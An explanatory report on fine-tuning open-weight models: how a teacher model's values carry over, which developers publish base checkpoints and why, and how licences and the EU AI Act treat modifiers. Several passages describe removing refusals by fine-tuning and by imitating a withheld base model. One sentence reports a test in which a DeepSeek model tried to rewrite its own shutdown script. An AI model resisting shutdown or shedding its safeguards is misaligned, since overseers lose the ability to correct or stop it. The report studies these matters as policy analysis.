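Nous Research chose values for Arete-27B by choosing a teacher, Inkling, to write its training answers. Inkling did best on Nous Research's own test, and Arete nearly matched it in avoiding the Chinese state's account. On facts, Arete closed only a little over a third of the gap between Qwen and Inkling when all three models used the same sampling setting. Arete picked up Inkling's framing more completely than its knowledge, perhaps because a model needs far fewer examples to learn a manner of answering than to learn facts.

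A teacher model also has views that the fine-tuner did not set out to copy, such as a leaning on American politics, and Nous Research's test would not detect them. The company worries that leading developers have similar worldviews and that their models could fail in the same ways. If many fine-tuners used the same teacher, its views could also make their models more alike, even if they started from different checkpoints.

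### Starting checkpoint and source of data

Fine-tuning on answers written by people gives a model those people's habits instead of a teacher model's. Willison describes a version of LLaMA that the hosting company Replicate trained on 60,000 lines of dialogue from *The Simpsons*, which could then write new lines for the show's characters. He also describes a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Ross Lazerowitz trained on 140,000 of his own Slack messages. It replied "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning" when Lazerowitz asked it for a 500-word blog post.

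The table sorts these models by who wrote the answers, because a dataset such as WildChat can have human-written prompts and model-written answers. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 Turbo as an assistant, though it is not an open-weight release.

| Starting checkpoint | People wrote the answers | A model wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Replicate's *Simpsons* model, from LLaMA | WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, from LLaMA 7B, with ChatGPT as teacher |
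| Already trained as an assistant | Lazerowitz's Slack model, from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Arete-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B, with Inkling as teacher |

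## Why do developers release or withhold base weights?

A fine-tuner can start from a base checkpoint only if the developer has published one, and the developers of several leading open-weight models have not. Some companies publish base checkpoints for only some of their models. Developers who publish a base checkpoint often say what it is for, but those who withhold one rarely explain why, so most accounts of their motives are outsiders' guesses.

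### Which models have a public base checkpoint?

The table covers releases available in December 2026. The licence listed is the base checkpoint's, so the cell is empty for releases without a base checkpoint.

| Model family | Public base checkpoint? | Licence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Yes for the smaller sizes, no for 32B and 235B | Apache 2.0 | |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Yes for some sizes, including 2B and 9B, no for 27B | Apache 2.0 (9B) | Fine-tuning and research |
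| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | No for 27B | | |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | | |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | None among the released checkpoints | | |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Yes, from two points in training | Apache 2.0 | Research on pretraining, fine-tuning |
| Seed-OSS 36B (ByteDance) | Yes, with and without instruction data | Apache 2.0 | Research on post-training |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Yes | Apache 2.0 | |
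| DeepSeek V4 | Yes, for both sizes | MIT | |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Modified MIT | Fine-tuning and custom products |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | None listed | | |

Base checkpoints also exist for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, all from 2025. Each developer has since published newer models, and a fine-tuner would have to check whether those have base checkpoints too.

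Moonshot AI's releases show that a developer's earlier release of base weights is a poor guide to whether it will release them for later models. *Kimi-K2-Base* recommends that checkpoint to researchers and builders "who want full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions". The company also published a base for a smaller model in October 2025, which Featherless' *Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Base* (2025) lists under the MIT licence. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announced the release of the "full" model weights, meaning all the weights of the finished model, but the page lists no base. Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Those weights did not provide the missing base, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more post-training.

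A developer can also encourage fine-tuning without releasing a base model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes Inkling as meant to be fine-tuned for particular fields. The checkpoints it lists are all of the finished model, in two sizes and at different numerical precisions.

It can be unclear how a checkpoint labelled "Base" was trained. The page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes it as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The second label may be a mistake copied from the instruct release's page. Whichever label is right, the team trained the chat markers, so the training data probably included conversations.

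### Qwen3 and its successors

When Alibaba published Qwen3 in April 2025, it released base checkpoints for most sizes, but it released the 32B model and the largest model, which has 235 billion weights, only in finished form. Nathan Lambert wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that the omission had "important ramifications for research".

The correction did not list those ramifications, but one appeared within months. When Moonshot AI compared its K2 base checkpoint with other public ones, it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation. *Kimi K2 Base* explains that Alibaba had not published the base of Qwen3's largest model.

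Alibaba continued to publish base weights for some models but not others. For Qwen3.5, released in early 2026, it published several bases, including one for the 9B model, which Featherless' *Qwen3.5-9B-Base* (2026) lists under the Apache 2.0 licence. It did not publish one for the 27B model. After Qwen3.8-27B came out in August, a user opened a discussion titled "Base model, PLEASE!!!" on its Qwen page. Someone replied that the base was Qwen3.5-27B-Base, then found that Alibaba had never published that checkpoint. Another user asked the company to release at least that one.

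Nobody in the discussion gave a reason for the omission. The Qwen team's list of releases does not mention a base for the larger Qwen3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion weights. This is only weak evidence that none was released, because the list also leaves out the Qwen3.5 bases that do exist.

Comparing a model before and after post-training can help show where Chinese state framing comes from. Bladon and Bent could do this for Qwen 2.5 because both checkpoints were public. Nobody outside Alibaba can do it for Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Nous Research turned into Arete, because Alibaba hasn't released the base.

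The reason may be commercial, since Alibaba has been more generous with its smaller models. The finished Qwen3.8-27B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the 2.4-trillion-weight model has licensing limits, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. But size does not explain what other developers do, since DeepSeek published bases for both V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights.

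### Arguments for releasing a base checkpoint

Developers who publish base checkpoints mostly mention research and adaptation. Alibaba's page for the 9B base adds experiments with examples placed in the prompt.

In a policy dated 3 December 2026, DeepSeek argued for publishing weights of any kind, saying that openness speeds up academic research, supports economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how models behave, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The argument about inspection applies especially well to base checkpoints, because outsiders need both the base and post-trained weights to tell what post-training changed.

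The argument from adaptation applies mainly to groups such as Nous Research, which have enough data to build a whole assistant. Few such groups exist, but their models can reach many users.

Publishing a base model may also help a developer win users, though this is mainly outsiders' inference. The page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base recorded about 430,000 downloads in a month, compared with about 42,000 for Kimi K2's far larger base. Automated systems can download the same file many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users, but they suggest interest beyond a few laboratories.

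Releasing a base model could particularly help Chinese developers whose finished models worry Western companies. Lambert reported that many such companies would not use Qwen or DeepSeek models even on their own computers, mainly because they feared "indirect influence of Chinese values". With a base checkpoint, a company could at least do all the post-training itself, but it would still have to trust the pretraining data. Lambert thought developers would need to publish that data to reassure these customers fully. Waight and colleagues' experiment with state-scripted news suggests that this concern is reasonable.

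Some commercial reasons for releasing weights apply only to the finished model. Turing Post reports Lambert's suggestion that gpt-oss was a "scorched earth policy", in which OpenAI gave away a strong model to undercut competitors at the cheaper end of the market before launching GPT-5. If that was the aim, releasing the instruct model was enough, since customers looking for a cheap assistant have little use for a base checkpoint.

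### Meta's case for a lightly filtered base

Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper gave one of the fullest public explanations of what a base checkpoint should contain. Meta published both base and chat versions. The pretraining data excluded some websites that had a lot of personal information, but Meta did not filter the text for toxic content.

Meta gave three reasons in the paper. A model trained on hateful text can be more useful for tasks such as detecting it. Aggressive filters can accidentally remove text by or about particular groups, because words that describe those groups often appear in abuse. Meta also believed that a model trained on such text needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in post-training.

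In Meta's own tests on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, about a quarter of the largest Llama 2 base checkpoint's continuations were toxic, compared with almost none of the chat version's. Meta therefore warned that developers should deploy Llama 2 models only after significant safety tuning.

Later work gives Meta's third reason some support. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. But the experiment tested choices in invented dilemmas, so the result may not apply to toxic language. The benefit also depends on safety tuning. If someone trains a lightly filtered base model on recipes and releases it as a cooking assistant, that model has learned from toxic text without the later correction.

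Google filtered Gemma's data more, and OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for harmful content, with a focus on hazardous biology knowledge. A developer could combine the two approaches by leaving in offensive language, which post-training can address, and removing dangerous technical details.

### Arguments for withholding it

Developers discuss misuse more than any other reason, but usually as a risk of open weights in general. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could fine-tune a released model to get around its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then withdraw access or add protections. These risks apply to instruct models as well as base models. The card gives no reason for withholding the base model.

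OpenAI's own tests make misuse a less convincing explanation for that omission. The company fine-tuned private copies of gpt-oss-120b as a determined attacker might, to see how dangerous the model could become in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An internal advisory group concluded that even these copies stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already did about as well. OpenAI was willing to release a model that others could alter in this way, so releasing the base checkpoint too probably would not have added much danger of the same kind.

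A base model could make casual misuse easier because users would not have to remove refusals, but it would be awkward to use and might sometimes refuse anyway. The extra risk is therefore greatest from people who can prompt a base model well but can't fine-tune an instruct model. That group is probably small, and fewer of its members need a base model once someone publishes a version of the instruct model with its refusals removed.

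Some critics object to releasing any weights. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi calls releasing weights inherently dangerous and thinks OpenAI gave in to pressure. This argument applies to instruction-tuned weights as well as base weights, so it doesn't support the common compromise of releasing only the instruction-tuned version.

Developers can also respond to misuse in ways that affect every version of a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot reduced the hacking data used for the model before releasing its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a new policy that requires separate approval for a hosted service and for downloadable weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will compare each candidate with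 the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. Neither report mentions a separate rule for base checkpoints.

Reputation is a more plausible reason to withhold the base model specifically, although no developer in the table gives it. A base model may continue a racist forum post in the same style, and a screenshot of that output would carry the developer's name. The Llama 2 figures are a rough indication of how often this could happen with lightly filtered data. Post-training greatly reduces the problem, so a developer worried about embarrassment has a good reason to release only the post-trained model.

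Outsiders can also infer a competitive reason for withholding base weights. Pretraining is usually the longest and most expensive stage, and a rival who starts from a public base gets it for free. Post-training can add a lot of commercial value. Moonshot reports that more post-training alone raised K3's score on one of its internal coding tests from 55.95% to 61.2%. A competitor with the K3 base could try to get similar gains with its own post-training and sell the result.

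However, a competitor can still build on the finished model, so withholding the base only limits what the competitor can easily change. OpenAI withheld the gpt-oss base, and Fortune (2025) noted that the training data and methods behind its most advanced models also remained secret. That data and those methods would probably help a competitor more than the gpt-oss base would.

A developer can use a licence to protect its commercial interests without withholding anything. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the paragraph that Moonshot added to the MIT licence for K2. It requires a product to prominently display "Kimi K2" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The rule also covers products based on derivatives of the model, so a company above either threshold would have to display the name even if it had started from K2's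 base and trained away every mention of Kimi.

### Does withholding the base work?

OpenAI withheld the base weights of its gpt-oss models, but within two weeks of the release a researcher published an altered version of the smaller one that imitates a base checkpoint. According to VentureBeat, the altered model answers some requests the original refuses.

The substitute's author claims to have recovered the base's behaviour "with some error" and does not claim to have recovered its weights. The substitute sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation. Making it took expertise and computing power that would not have been needed if the base had been published, but one person did that work and everyone else can now download the result.

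How much the imperfections matter depends on what someone wants to do. They matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to study post-training. Let e be the change that turns the finished model into the imitation, whose weights are then B + D + e. Subtracting the imitation from the finished model gives

(B + D) − (B + D + e) = −e

This is the imitator's own change with its sign reversed, and it is not reliable evidence about D. A researcher who found a political leaning in the imitation could not tell whether it came from OpenAI's pretraining or was left over from its post-training. A fine-tuner who wanted to avoid OpenAI's persona would face the same uncertainty.

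Someone who only wants answers that OpenAI trained the model to refuse can use a modified instruct release and does not need an accurate copy of the base. Fine-tuners have made such models, including Dolphin X1, without access to a base. Withholding the base is therefore likely to hinder research more than misuse.

Withholding base weights may still partly protect a developer's reputation and competitive position, even if it only delays others or leaves them with an imperfect substitute. If the imitation produces something offensive, OpenAI can truthfully say that someone else made that model. A competitor can't be sure how closely the imitation matches the original, and may prefer to build on a real base model from another company. But withholding prevents misuse only if people can't get comparable behaviour elsewhere, and the gpt-oss case suggests that they can.

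### Model cards and licences

A developer that publishes weights gives up control over how people run them, and in its documents it passes much of the responsibility to those people. OpenAI says in its card that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models, and that others will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe. Alibaba warns on its page for the 9B base that the checkpoint is not meant for direct interaction, which leaves the fine-tuner to make it fit for users.

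The guardrails that a developer runs on its own servers can greatly change how a model behaves. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Someone who downloads the weights has to replace those guardrails or do without them.

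Licences do little to ensure that people who build on base weights add safety training. DeepSeek (2026) applies its terms of service to people who use V4 through its servers, but only the MIT licence to those who download the weights. That licence lets people use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims any warranty. Neither it nor the Apache 2.0 licence contains rules about safe use, though OpenAI added a separate usage policy for gpt-oss. None of these documents requires someone who starts from a base checkpoint to do more safety training than someone who starts from an instruct release.

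Governments may also treat a fine-tuned model differently depending on its origin. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell how the order would apply to models that others had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their answers. If it covered both, a fine-tuner could not avoid it by retraining a DeepSeek model to change its political answers, or by training an American base model on DeepSeek's answers.

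### The European test for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

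The test therefore does not depend on whether the modifier started from a base checkpoint or an instruct release. The guidelines treat pretraining and the same developer's later training as parts of one model's lifecycle. The choice matters only indirectly, because building an assistant from a base checkpoint usually takes more computation.

Even large fine-tuning projects fall far below the limit. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so when someone trains all the weights of an existing model, the compute can be compared by counting tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the one-third limit at about 5 trillion. Nous Research used 56 billion for Hermes 4 405B, about a ninetieth of that limit.

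Sometimes a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the developer used. The limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is then a third of 10²³ operations. For a model with 27 billion weights, this is equivalent to about 200 billion tokens:

10²³ / (3 × 6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹

Arete was trained on 53 million tokens, nearly 4,000 times fewer, and this removed most of the Chinese state framing from its answers. The amount of computation used may be a reasonable guide to whether a modifier has made a model more capable, but it poorly predicts changes in the model's values. Someone could remove most of a model's refusals or reverse its politics while staying far below the limit, and a company that continued pretraining on trillions of tokens of ordinary text might exceed it without changing either.

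For an ordinary general-purpose model, modifiers who exceed the limit have duties only for their modification, including the data they added. Those who stay below it may still have other duties under the Act if they offer the model to the public as part of a product. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, whichever checkpoint the chatbot was built from.
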